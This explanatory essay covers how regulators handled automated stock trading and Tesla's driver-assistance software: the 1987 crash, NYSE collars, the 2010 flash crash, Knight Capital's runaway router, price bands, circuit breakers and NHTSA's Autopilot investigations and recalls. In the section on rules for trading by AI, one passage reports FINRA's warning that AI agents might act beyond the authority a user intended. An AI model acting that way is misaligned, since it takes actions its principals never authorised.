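Washington's Metro gave up automatic driving for 15 years over a fault that the automatic driving had not caused. Stock exchanges and their regulators have usually let automated trading continue after accidents, but limited how far prices could move, or how much a firm could trade, before trading was stopped. The main exception was a set of restrictions that the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) placed on computer-assisted trades after the crash of 1987 and removed twenty years later.

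### Program trading in 1987

Program trading meant buying or selling a basket of stocks at once. Computers worked out the orders, and an electronic system called DOT sent them to the NYSE floor, where people still matched buyers with sellers. Two kinds of program trading became notorious.

The first was portfolio insurance, in which a fund sells stocks as they fall to keep its losses within a set limit. Suppose a fund has $100 million and wants to keep at least $90 million. A simple rule is to hold stocks worth five times the amount by which its value exceeds $90 million, so it starts with $50 million in stocks and $50 million in cash. If stocks fall 10%, the fund is worth $95 million and the rule allows only $25 million in stocks, so the fund must sell $20 million of the $45 million it still holds. The rule requires this sale regardless of whether the price is reasonable or anyone wants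 to buy.

Portfolio insurers often sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows an index such as the S&P 500, because these were cheaper and quicker to trade than the stocks. Heavy selling could push the price of the futures below the value of the stocks. Traders then profited by buying the futures and selling the stocks. This practice, called index arbitrage, spread price falls from Chicago's futures market to New York's stock market.

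On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. Over four trading days it fell 31%, and American stocks lost about $1 trillion, though only 3% of shares changed hands. The Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) concluded that bad trade figures and a tax proposal had started the decline. Portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds then sold heavily regardless of price, and other traders sold because they expected more of the same. On the Monday, three insurers sold nearly $2 billion of stock, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Their strategy assumed that they could always find buyers, which the report called an "illusion of liquidity".

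The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 1988) disagreed. It argued that a spiral between the two kinds of program trading could explain at most a brief, limited adjustment, which resulted from a general fall in prices and did not cause it. Markets in countries with hardly any program trading also fell steeply that month, which supports the CFTC's view of what started the crash. This is weaker evidence against the Brady report's main claim, that mechanical selling made the American fall faster and deeper.

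The Brady report also gives a reason not to blame index arbitrage. By midday on 19 October, the DOT order system had become useless for arbitrage, and prices in the futures and stock markets were no longer linked. Both markets then came close to free fall.

### Halts for everyone and collars for programs

The Brady report recommended circuit breakers, meaning price limits and trading halts coordinated across markets. From October 1988, a 250-point fall in the Dow, then about 12%, would stop stock trading for an hour, and a 400-point fall would stop it for two. These halts applied to both people and computers.

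The NYSE also adopted Rule 80A, which applied only to program trades. Its first version, approved in April 1988, restricted the entry of such orders into the exchange's electronic systems when the Dow moved 50 points. Prices plunged again on 13 October 1989, and the public blamed program trading. In response, the exchange proposed requiring index arbitrage to be "stabilizing" when markets were volatile. Most of the comment letters opposed the proposal, according to WatersTechnology's *Proposed Curbs On Programs Meet Opposition*, but it took effect in 1990.

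These restrictions became known as collars. If the Dow had fallen 50 points since the previous close, an index arbitrageur could sell a stock only on an uptick. For a stock that had just dropped from $40.10 to $40.00, that meant waiting for a buyer who would pay more than $40.00. If the Dow had risen 50 points, an index arbitrageur could buy a stock only on a downtick. The exchange lifted the collar once the Dow came back to within 25 points of the previous close.

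Under a second measure, the sidecar, the exchange set program orders aside for five minutes if S&P 500 futures fell 12 points. During that time it paired off the buy and sell orders, and then it told its floor traders how many were left over.

So the collars restricted the arbitrage that linked the two markets but did not stop portfolio insurers from selling futures in Chicago. They only partly revoked trust in automated trading, and they restricted the practice that was less clearly to blame for the crash.

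### How the collars came off

The collars' 50-point threshold was about 2.5% of the Dow in 1988 but about 0.6% ten years later. The collars came into force 9 times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998, a year with 252 trading days. In 1999 the exchange therefore replaced the 50-point threshold with one of 2%, which would have triggered the collars 42 times in 1998. It also dropped the sidecar, because traders sent in few program orders while it was in force.

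The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, approved both changes but doubted that the exchange should keep the rest. The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change by the New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (1999) says there may be little sense in singling out index arbitrage, which keeps prices aligned across markets. The investment firm Neuberger Berman objected that wider collars would lead to more arbitrage and larger daily price swings, at the expense of small investors. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) wanted the collars eventually removed and cited two academic studies against them. It also had a commercial interest, since arbitrageurs were customers for its futures.

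The NYSE removed the collars in October 2007. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2007) lists its reasons. The exchange believed that collars did not affect volatility and that markets were just as likely to reverse direction without them. The collars also covered only one trading strategy, while traders now used many others. The exchange had not asked for comments, and the SEC let the change take effect on filing.

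Program traders got their full authority back, with no new condition on how the programs traded, because the restriction seemed pointless. Nobody had to show that the programs had become safer. By contrast, the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again after engineers had changed MCAS and analysed the result. The filing also gives little evidence against the restriction. It reports how often the collars took effect but includes no measurements of volatility with and without them.

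### Faster markets without a safety test

By 2007 program trading was a small part of the automation of stock markets. Computers had taken over matching buyers with sellers, and high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, had replaced many of the people on the trading floors. An SEC rule adopted in 2005 sped up this change. It prohibited bypassing an exchange's best price for a worse one elsewhere, but only if other traders' computers could trade at the best price immediately.

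The evidence in favour of automated trading was that trades became faster and cheaper. On the NYSE, the time to complete a small order fell from about ten seconds in January 2005 to less than one second in October 2009. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) explain that costs fell because a firm can use the same technology in many markets with little alteration, so each additional market adds little cost. They add that the benefits went disproportionately to the firms that owned the technology.

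No regulator set a maximum acceptable rate of market failures, as Britain's did for automatic landing, or required a failure analysis before a firm could switch on a new trading program. A good record could not have filled the gap. Ten years of trading is about 2,520 days, and by the rule of three, ten years without a crash would show only that crashes come less often than once every

2,520 / 3 = 840 trading days

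or a little over three years. Even that assumes an unchanging market, and firms alter their programs all the time.

### The flash crash, minute by minute

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, investors were already nervous about Europe's debt crisis. The trouble started in the E-mini, an S&P 500 futures contract that trades only electronically, on the CME. SEC and CFTC staff reconstructed the events in a joint report that September, which Kirilenko and colleagues quote at length. Times below are Eastern, and the two individual stock prices come from CME Group, which owns the exchange.

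| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | High-frequency traders and other buyers absorb the first sales |
| 2:41 to 2:45 | High-frequency traders begin selling too, and the price drops steeply |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the morning's level; the CME's computers pause the E-mini for five seconds |
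| 2:45:33 | E-mini trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| 2:47:15 | Procter & Gamble reaches its low of $39.37, down about 37% |
| 2:47:54 | The consulting firm Accenture, at about $40 two minutes earlier, trades at one cent |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back where it started, and most stocks are trading normally |

Waddell & Reed's program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program would sell 900 in the next, and if it traded 80,000, the program would sell 7,200. Volume during the crash was nearly eight times its earlier level, but high volume doesn't always mean that there are many real buyers. In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded about 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, and ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

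Individual stocks kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many firms had stopped their trading programs, so some sell orders were filled at stub quotes, placeholder bids as low as a cent that nobody expected to trade at. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at least 60% away from the 2:40 price.

### The dispute over the cause

The joint report treated the large sale as the trigger for a fall in an already fragile market. CME Group (2010) objected the day after the report's release, saying that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes and did more than half of its selling while prices were rising. The second point is consistent with the official count, in which the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. But a seller can start a fall without making most of the sales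 at the end of it, and CME Group was defending both a customer and its own market.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. These traders were much more likely than traditional market makers to take the last 100 contracts at a price just before the price moved. On a calm day this only speeds up small price changes, but on 6 May it used up the remaining buy orders while the traders were selling what they had bought earlier.

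Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, became a new suspect in the crash when the CFTC (2015) charged him with spoofing, or placing orders he meant to cancel in order to mislead other traders. His program kept four to six very large sell orders close to the market price, but just far enough away that they would not trade. It had run for more than two hours before the crash, with nearly $200 million in orders. According to the CFTC, Sarao later admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that he spent four months in a London jail and then, after helping the government to identify other cheats, received a year's home detention.

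His admission doesn't establish that he caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-mini order at millisecond intervals and found that large orders so far from the market price had almost no effect on later prices. They judged it highly unlikely that Sarao was the cause and sided with the joint report. They could not rule him out, because other firms' programs, which are secret, might have been monitoring such orders. Nobody could rerun the market with one participant removed, whereas aviation investigators can recover a flight recorder and test the same software in a simulator.

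Even the five-second pause's role in the recovery is disputed. CME Group says the pause led to the recovery by giving buyers time to enter orders. Aldrich and colleagues suggest another possible cause. Reports of some trades were reaching the market increasingly late, and when the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labelling them as late. Prices recovered immediately afterwards, perhaps because traders could again tell which prices were current.

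### Price bands for single stocks

A price limit can work whatever starts the fall. The NYSE already had one on 6 May and slowed trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture, but orders went to other exchanges, where there were fewer buyers, so a limit had to apply everywhere at once. From June 2010, regulators tried a five-minute pause on all exchanges for any large stock that moved 10% in five minutes. But the pause came only after a bad trade had gone through, so a single typing mistake could halt trading in a healthy stock.

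Price bands, which replaced the pauses from April 2013, prevent the bad trade itself. The NYSE had to retire its own system and objected, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures*. For most of the day, the stock of a large company can trade only within 5% of its average price over the previous five minutes. Smaller companies get wider bands. Take Accenture at an average of $40:

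1. The band runs from $40 × 0.95 = $38 to $40 × 1.05 = $42, and no exchange may carry out a trade outside it.
2. If sellers are offering stock at $38 and buyers don't take all of it within 15 seconds, trading pauses everywhere for five minutes.
3. The stock's home exchange collects orders during the pause and reopens trading with an auction at a single price.

Accenture's shares could not have fallen to one cent under this rule. They could still have fallen a long way, because the bands move down with the average price and so limit only the speed of a fall. When a price falls steadily, its five-minute average lags it by about two and a half minutes. A stock falling 1.5% a minute would therefore be less than 4% below its average, which is still inside the band. The E-mini fell at about that speed in the worst minutes of the flash crash, so trading in a stock that only kept pace with the market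 might never have paused.

The price bands have also caused problems. On 24 August 2015, when selling was heavy at the open, they paused trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of stocks, and traders could not value a fund while some of its stocks were not trading. Regulators later changed how paused securities reopen.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

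Price bands do little for a firm whose own program is trading by mistake at ordinary prices. In 2012 Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American stocks, handling about a tenth of the total. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces its failure to Power Peg, a feature of the software that sent its orders to the exchanges. The software split a customer's order, the parent, into smaller child orders, and a counter in Power Peg stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest the remaining Power Peg code.

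In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for an NYSE program due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

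When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete because it no longer had its counter. Knight's engineers tried to find the fault while the system continued trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which caused them to run Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, the fault turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and sold short (sold without owning it) another $3.15 billion. It lost over $460 million. Emergency investment kept the company in business, and it merged with a rival the next year.

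Senior staff at Knight had seen the positions building up since the market opened. The positions appeared in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped orders when the account exceeded it. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, raised no alarm, and ran late when trading was heavy. Knight relied on its staff to step in when the system failed, and the system was adding about $150 million of unwanted positions a minute.

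### The market access rule

Knight was already breaking a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010, and its main requirements took effect in July 2011. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would put the firm or a customer over a pre-set limit, or if its price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

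The SEC found that Knight had failed on nearly every point. Knight checked orders earlier in the chain but did not compare the orders leaving its router with those entering it. It had no firm-wide limit that could stop orders automatically. Its chief executive had certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, because of a drafting error he had not noticed. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million through another mistake, involving test data, and had fixed that system without considering whether others could fail in a similar way.

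A rough calculation shows how much a working limit would have saved. If the positions grew at a steady rate, a firm-wide cap of $100 million would have stopped the router after

100 / (6,650 / 45) ≈ 0.68 minutes

or 41 seconds. In proportion, the loss would have been about $7 million. The cap would have needed no knowledge of Power Peg, just as a price band needs no theory of the flash crash.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as the first enforcement action under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of Knight's loss from the accident, so the loss was probably the stronger warning to other firms. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software and limits, but the SEC did not take away its right to trade automatically.

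### Why the machines kept trading

In a survey a month after the flash crash, over 80% of American advisers to small investors named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as a primary contributor. Some people called for a ban, and others for a tax on trades or a limit on how many messages a trader could send. Kirilenko and colleagues argued that firms would pass such costs on to other investors, and preferred short pauses. Regulators mostly chose measures like short pauses. The harshest penalty after the flash crash was the CFTC's permanent trading ban on one person, Sarao.

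Regulators could be more tolerant after the flash crash than in aviation because prices had recovered within the hour and the exchanges could cancel the worst trades. Unlike aviation regulators with the 737 MAX, they also had no single system to suspend, since the crash came from many firms' programs reacting to one another. Nor could people take over again, as drivers can on a railway, because most floor traders had gone by 2010 and could not have handled the market's volume by hand.

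This tolerance leaves some investors with losses. If an investor's automatic sell order went through at half the normal price during the flash crash, for example, the sale stood, because the exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the normal price. Limits also leave the faulty program in place until someone finds it.

### Do the halts work?

The market-wide halts were first used on 27 October 1997, when the thresholds were falls of 350 and 550 points in the Dow. Trading stopped for half an hour after a 350-point fall, which was only about 4.5%. When it resumed, the Dow lost another 200 points in under 25 minutes, and the market closed early. Exchanges switched to percentage thresholds the next year. Since 2013, trading has stopped for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%.

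The 7% halt came into use four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread:

| Date | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −5.2% |

On three of these days the index closed lower than it was when trading paused, but its fall never reached 13%. The halts didn't stop the decline, which continued until 23 March, and they weren't meant to, since investors had good reason to sell. Nobody knows what would have happened without them. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended, and in 2022 the SEC made the rules permanent.

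Critics argue that halts can speed up selling. An investor who expects trading to stop when the market has fallen 7% has a reason to sell at 5%, while it is still possible, and if many do so, they trigger the halt. WatersTechnology's *Brady Panel Recommendations Leave Room For Interpretation* describes a related theme in the Brady report, that difficulty accessing the markets, including because of trading halts, had fuelled the 1987 fall.

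China provides the best evidence for the critics. On 4 January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt at 5% and a full closure at 7%. The market hit both limits that day and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. After the first halt that morning, prices fell the remaining two percentage points in a couple of minutes. The regulator suspended the system after four days. In the United States, the working group looked for the same rush to sell before the halts of March 2020 and did not find it. The most likely reason is that US prices must fall another six percentage points after the first halt to trigger the second, which also lasts only 15 minutes.

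### Rules for trading by AI

American regulators have so far relied mainly on these existing limits for trading by AI. The market access rule applies to an order whether a person, a conventional program or an AI model produced it. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest that arise when brokers and advisers use AI and similar tools with investors. That December, FINRA, which supervises American brokers, warned them that AI agents might act beyond the authority a user intended. It suggested that they consider how to restrict what agents can do and which actions should need a person's approval, but this guidance created no new duty.

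India has gone further and requires approval before use. Under rules its market regulator issued in February 2025, due to apply in full from April 2026, a broker needs the exchange's permission for each trading algorithm it offers to small investors. Every order the algorithm places must carry an identifying tag. If users can't see an algorithm's logic, its provider must register with the regulator and keep a report explaining the logic. The provider must register the algorithm again if the logic changes, which would be awkward for providers of AI models that change as they learn.

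## Tesla Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

American carmakers can release new driving software without a regulator's approval, as American trading firms can with new trading programs. In 2015 Tesla's cars began to steer themselves while a driver supervised. By September 2026 some Teslas with no steering wheel or pedals were carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas. Tesla decided to take each of these steps itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, usually steps in only after crashes. Its interventions have mostly led Tesla to monitor drivers more closely, without changing what the cars do.

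### Level 2 and level 4

The engineering society SAE International grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and take over whenever necessary. The driver is responsible for everything the car does, even if the software runs a red light. At level 4, nobody on board has to watch the road, because the car does all the driving under set conditions, such as within one city in reasonable weather, and brings itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong.

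Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles city streets, including turns and traffic lights. Tesla classifies both as level 2. Its robotaxis run a version of FSD without a driver, at level 4.

A level 2 car can drive from door to door without the driver touching anything. At level 4, the same software may drive the car in almost the same way, but there is no longer a person catching its mistakes.

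### Five expansions

| Date | What Tesla allowed | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Autopilot steers, with a driver supervising | Tesla's own testing |
| October 2021 | FSD beta for owners with high safety scores | How carefully each owner drove |
| November 2022 | FSD beta for every North American buyer | Miles driven between crashes |
| June 2025 | Robotaxi rides in Austin, with an employee in the passenger seat | Tesla's own testing |
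| September 2026 | Robotaxi rides in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals | Tesla's certificate that the car meets federal standards |

The safety score was the closest Tesla came to a trust ladder. From September 2021, owners who had paid for FSD could let Tesla score their driving on hard braking, sharp turns, following distance, collision warnings, and how often Autopilot shut off because they ignored its alerts. Tesla first admitted owners with perfect scores to the FSD beta, then lowered the threshold in steps.

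The score measured the driver as a fallback and provided almost no information about the software. That was sensible, since a level 2 car's safety depends on the driver supervising it. But the score requirement also meant that the beta's early record came from unusually careful drivers who knew Tesla was grading them. When Tesla dropped the requirement in November 2022, it gave the software to people who might supervise it less well, and the early record provided little evidence about how they would do.

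### The fatal crash in Florida

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the trailer should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds, but he did not brake or steer. His last recorded action, less than two minutes before the crash, was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph. The car's automatic emergency braking did not react either. At the time, carmakers built such systems to prevent rear-end collisions, and none of the companies NHTSA asked had designed theirs to brake for crossing traffic.

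Tesla replied that this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles on Autopilot, while the country as a whole had one every 94 million miles. One death is too few to support that comparison. After a single failure, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.74. The true rate could therefore have been as high as

4.74 / 130 million ≈ 3.6 deaths per 100 million miles

at 95% confidence, which is more than three times the national rate. The national figure also includes motorcycles, old cars and every kind of road.

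Autopilot checked that the driver was paying attention mainly by sensing small forces on the steering wheel. If it detected no hands for a while, it showed a message. A chime followed 15 seconds later, and a louder one 10 seconds after that. Five seconds later, the car began to slow down. At 74 mph, a car travels more than 3,200 feet in those 30 seconds, while the trailer had been visible for about 760 feet. The warnings could discourage drivers from habitually taking their hands off the wheel, but they came too slowly to make a distracted driver look up in time to avoid a particular hazard.

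In September 2016 Tesla changed the timing of the warnings and began disabling Autopilot for the rest of a drive if the driver ignored them. Tesla instructed drivers in the owner's manual to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but they could still switch it on anywhere. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, because the systems had worked as designed and the design required the driver's full attention.

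### The 40% fall in crashes

In the report that closed the investigation, NHTSA also compared how often airbags deployed in Teslas before and after Autosteer was installed, and found that the crash rate had dropped by almost 40%. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted the report's sentence about the drop the same day. Fortune (2017) reported that the data supported his claim that Autopilot was preventing accidents and even saving lives.

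The agency published neither the number of crashes nor the number of miles. Quality Control Systems Corp., a research firm in Maryland, asked for them in February 2017. It had received no decision by late June, so it sued. NHTSA told the firm in July that it had refused the request, on the grounds that releasing the data was likely to cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After the court ruled against the agency, the government handed over the data in November 2018. The totals were

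before Autosteer: 86 / 64.8 million miles ≈ 1.33 per million miles

after Autosteer: 192 / 235.9 million miles ≈ 0.81 per million miles

which is a fall of 39%. The arithmetic was correct, but Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) found that many of the miles were missing.

For thousands of cars, Tesla had supplied one odometer reading from some time before Autosteer was installed and another from some time after. NHTSA ignored the miles between the two readings. Suppose a car drove 10,000 miles and crashed once before it got Autosteer, but its last reading before the installation was at 2,000 miles. NHTSA's method would count one crash in 2,000 miles, five times the true rate. Most of the missing miles belonged to cars with few recorded miles before Autosteer, so leaving them out made driving without Autosteer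 look more dangerous than it was.

Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had complete readings. In those cars, the rate rose by 59% after the installation, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles.

The re-analysis shows that the data could not support a 40% fall, but it doesn't show that Autosteer caused crashes. The complete readings cover 13% of the cars, which may not resemble the rest. The firm also noticed that cars with more miles in these data were less likely to have had a crash, which makes little sense, and it said the rate had risen "if these data are to be believed". Even a real fall might have had another cause. The Drive mentions automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had found to reduce frontal collisions by 40%. Both of NHTSA's rates covered all driving, whether or not Autosteer was on.

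Insurance records showed a smaller effect. According to Quality Control Systems Corp., the Highway Loss Data Institute found 13% fewer collision claims for cars with Autopilot enabled, but no significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property. NHTSA told Autocar in 2019 that it was reviewing the re-analysis "with interest". By then Tesla had repeatedly cited the 40% figure to defend itself after fatal crashes.

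### Miles between crashes

Since 2018 Tesla has published its own comparison of crash rates with and without Autopilot. For the last quarter of 2021 it reported one crash for every 4.31 million miles on Autopilot and one for every 1.59 million miles in Teslas driven without it. It put the national average at one every 484,000 miles. By these figures, Autopilot looked 2.7 times as safe as a person driving a Tesla without it and nearly nine times as safe as the average American driver.

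People use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose that Autopilot and human drivers are equally safe, with one crash per 5 million miles on highways and one per million elsewhere. If 90% of Autopilot's miles and 40% of manual miles are on highways, then the crashes per million miles are

Autopilot: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28

manual: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.68

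In this example, Autopilot appears 2.4 times as safe even though it makes no difference to safety. The proportions are invented, but they show that the choice of road alone could produce a gap about as large as the one Tesla reported.

The comparison with the whole country also mixes the effect of Autopilot with differences in cars and drivers. Teslas are newer than the average American car and have better crash protection and automatic braking. They also cost more, so their owners differ from other drivers in age and income. Drivers can switch Autopilot off when the road looks difficult, so the hardest miles are counted as manual driving.

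Tesla and the government don't even count the same crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that Tesla largely learns of a crash only if it sets off an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. Only 18% of crashes reported to the police involve an airbag. If the national figure counted only those, it would be about

484,000 / 0.18 ≈ 2.7 million miles per crash

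and Autopilot's lead would shrink from nearly nine times to 1.6, before any allowance for highways. This correction is rough. One crash in the national count often involves two cars, so a count per car would make the national figure worse and Tesla's lead larger.

Tesla says its method is conservative because it counts any crash within five seconds of Autopilot switching off as an Autopilot crash, regardless of fault. After a critical newspaper investigation in December 2023, Tesla argued that the technology was saving lives and that withholding it would be "morally indefensible". In November 2025, the company began publishing separate FSD figures for highways and other roads. This deals with the largest distortion, but the cars and drivers still differ from the average.

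Some of the worst crashes may also be missing. Senator Markey's office pointed out in a 2026 letter to NHTSA that a car sends Tesla no data after a crash violent enough to destroy its transmitter. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that damage and poor phone coverage can affect what it records.

### Crashes an attentive driver could have avoided

In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into 11 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles or driven into scenes where crews were working. By June 2022 the count had risen to 16, including collisions with trucks displaying warning signs. These crashes had led to 15 injuries and one death, and the investigation had grown to cover 830,000 cars, according to Fortune (2022).

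Tesla's warnings had done little. Claims Journal's *US Agency Seeks Updated Responses from Tesla in Autopilot Probe* (2023) reports that nine of the 11 cars in the original group showed no driver engagement or alerts until the last minute before the crash, and that four gave no alert at all during their final period on Autopilot. Yet most drivers in the crashes under review had complied with Tesla's alert system, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall*. The article also says that the NTSB criticised Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" in 2020, after another fatal crash. The sensor counted a hand resting on the wheel as engagement even if the driver was looking at a phone.

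NHTSA eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside 377 because another driver was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on, or the evidence was unclear. Most of the others fell into three groups:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
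| The driver switched off the steering by accident, while the cruise control stayed on | 111 |

The crashes in the first group killed 14 people. For 109 of the crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes and more than ten in 19. Most drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

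NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other carmakers' level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak monitoring with a very capable system. In the other cars it tested, drivers could nudge the wheel and steering assistance would resume afterward. In a Tesla, the wheel resisted, and Autosteer switched off if the driver pushed harder, which discouraged drivers from taking part in the steering. The agency also thought the name Autopilot, which it had declined to consider in 2017, might encourage drivers to trust the car too much.

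### The recalls of 2023

Tesla usually carries out a software recall by sending an over-the-air update, which the car installs while parked, so the owner doesn't have to take it to a garage.

In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the FSD beta because the software could go straight from a turn-only lane, roll through a stop sign, or enter a junction on a yellow light without enough caution. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall, and it stopped giving the beta to new users until it had an update ready that changed how the cars drove.

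The larger recall, in December 2023, changed mainly how the car monitored its driver. It covered 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla in the country, and ended the investigation that had begun with the emergency vehicles. Its five parts appear in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers did not notice that the steering had switched off | An optional setting that switches off the cruise control too, so that the car slows down |
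| Drivers used Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs |
| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as Autopilot was on | More monitoring just after it starts |
| Drivers stopped paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs |
| Drivers missed the alerts | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models |

Drivers could still use Autopilot on roads other than highways. Restricting it to the roads it was meant for would have prevented some of the crashes, no matter how inattentive the driver was. The NTSB had recommended such limits to Tesla and other carmakers in 2017.

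The law partly explains why Tesla tightened the monitoring instead. To force a recall, NHTSA must show that a car has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. At level 2, the driver is expected to handle what the car fails to detect, so a car that misses a parked fire engine may be working as designed. NHTSA had concluded as much about the car that missed the trailer in Florida. The agency could more easily argue that Tesla should have foreseen that drivers would be inattentive and done more to prevent it. The carmaker also proposes the remedy. Customers had paid for these features, and Tesla could add a warning without taking anything away from drivers who were already careful.

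After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA stopped relying on pilots to react quickly and made Boeing limit what the software could do. NHTSA, by contrast, accepted a remedy from Tesla that still depended on the driver's reaction and was meant to make that reaction more likely.

### Whether the second recall worked

The update reached 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It is much less clear whether the update prevented crashes.

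In April 2024, four months after the recall, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. The agency had found 20 crashes of the three types above in cars that already had the update. Staff at its test centre, working with the cabin camera covered, could not identify any difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Owners had to find the new steering setting in a menu and could turn it off, even while driving. Tesla had also altered the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after releasing it, and had released other updates, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads, without making them part of the recall.

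From August 2022 to August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these types, or about 17 a month. The 20 crashes after the update came over four and a half months, or between four and five a month. That appears to be a large improvement, so the 20 crashes don't show that the update failed. But the later count was preliminary, covered only cars known to have the update, and may have missed crashes the agency did not yet know about. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which would allow a proper comparison. By December 2026 the agency did not appear to have published a conclusion.

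Tesla has since relaxed some of its monitoring of drivers who use FSD. In 2024 it stopped requiring them to keep touching the wheel as long as the cabin camera detected that they were watching the road. This may be an improvement, because a steering sensor can't detect when a driver looks away. In December 2025, however, Musk said that the latest version would let drivers text, depending on the traffic around them. Tesla could make this change with an update, as it had when it tightened the rules. Most states prohibit texting while driving.

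### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

| Subject | Opened | Cars | Reports | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a parked car by phone | Early 2025 | 2.6 million | About 100 crashes, no injuries | Closed in April 2026 |
| Poor visibility | October 2024 | 3.2 million | 9 crashes, 1 death | Upgraded in March 2026; questions to Tesla in July |
| Traffic violations | October 2025 | 2.9 million | 58 reports, 14 crashes, 23 injuries | Questions to Tesla in December 2025 |

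NHTSA closed the inquiry into the phone feature because the crashes happened at low speed and caused only minor damage, and because Tesla had updated the software, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The other two inquiries are more serious. Electrek describes a separate inquiry into how Tesla reports crashes.

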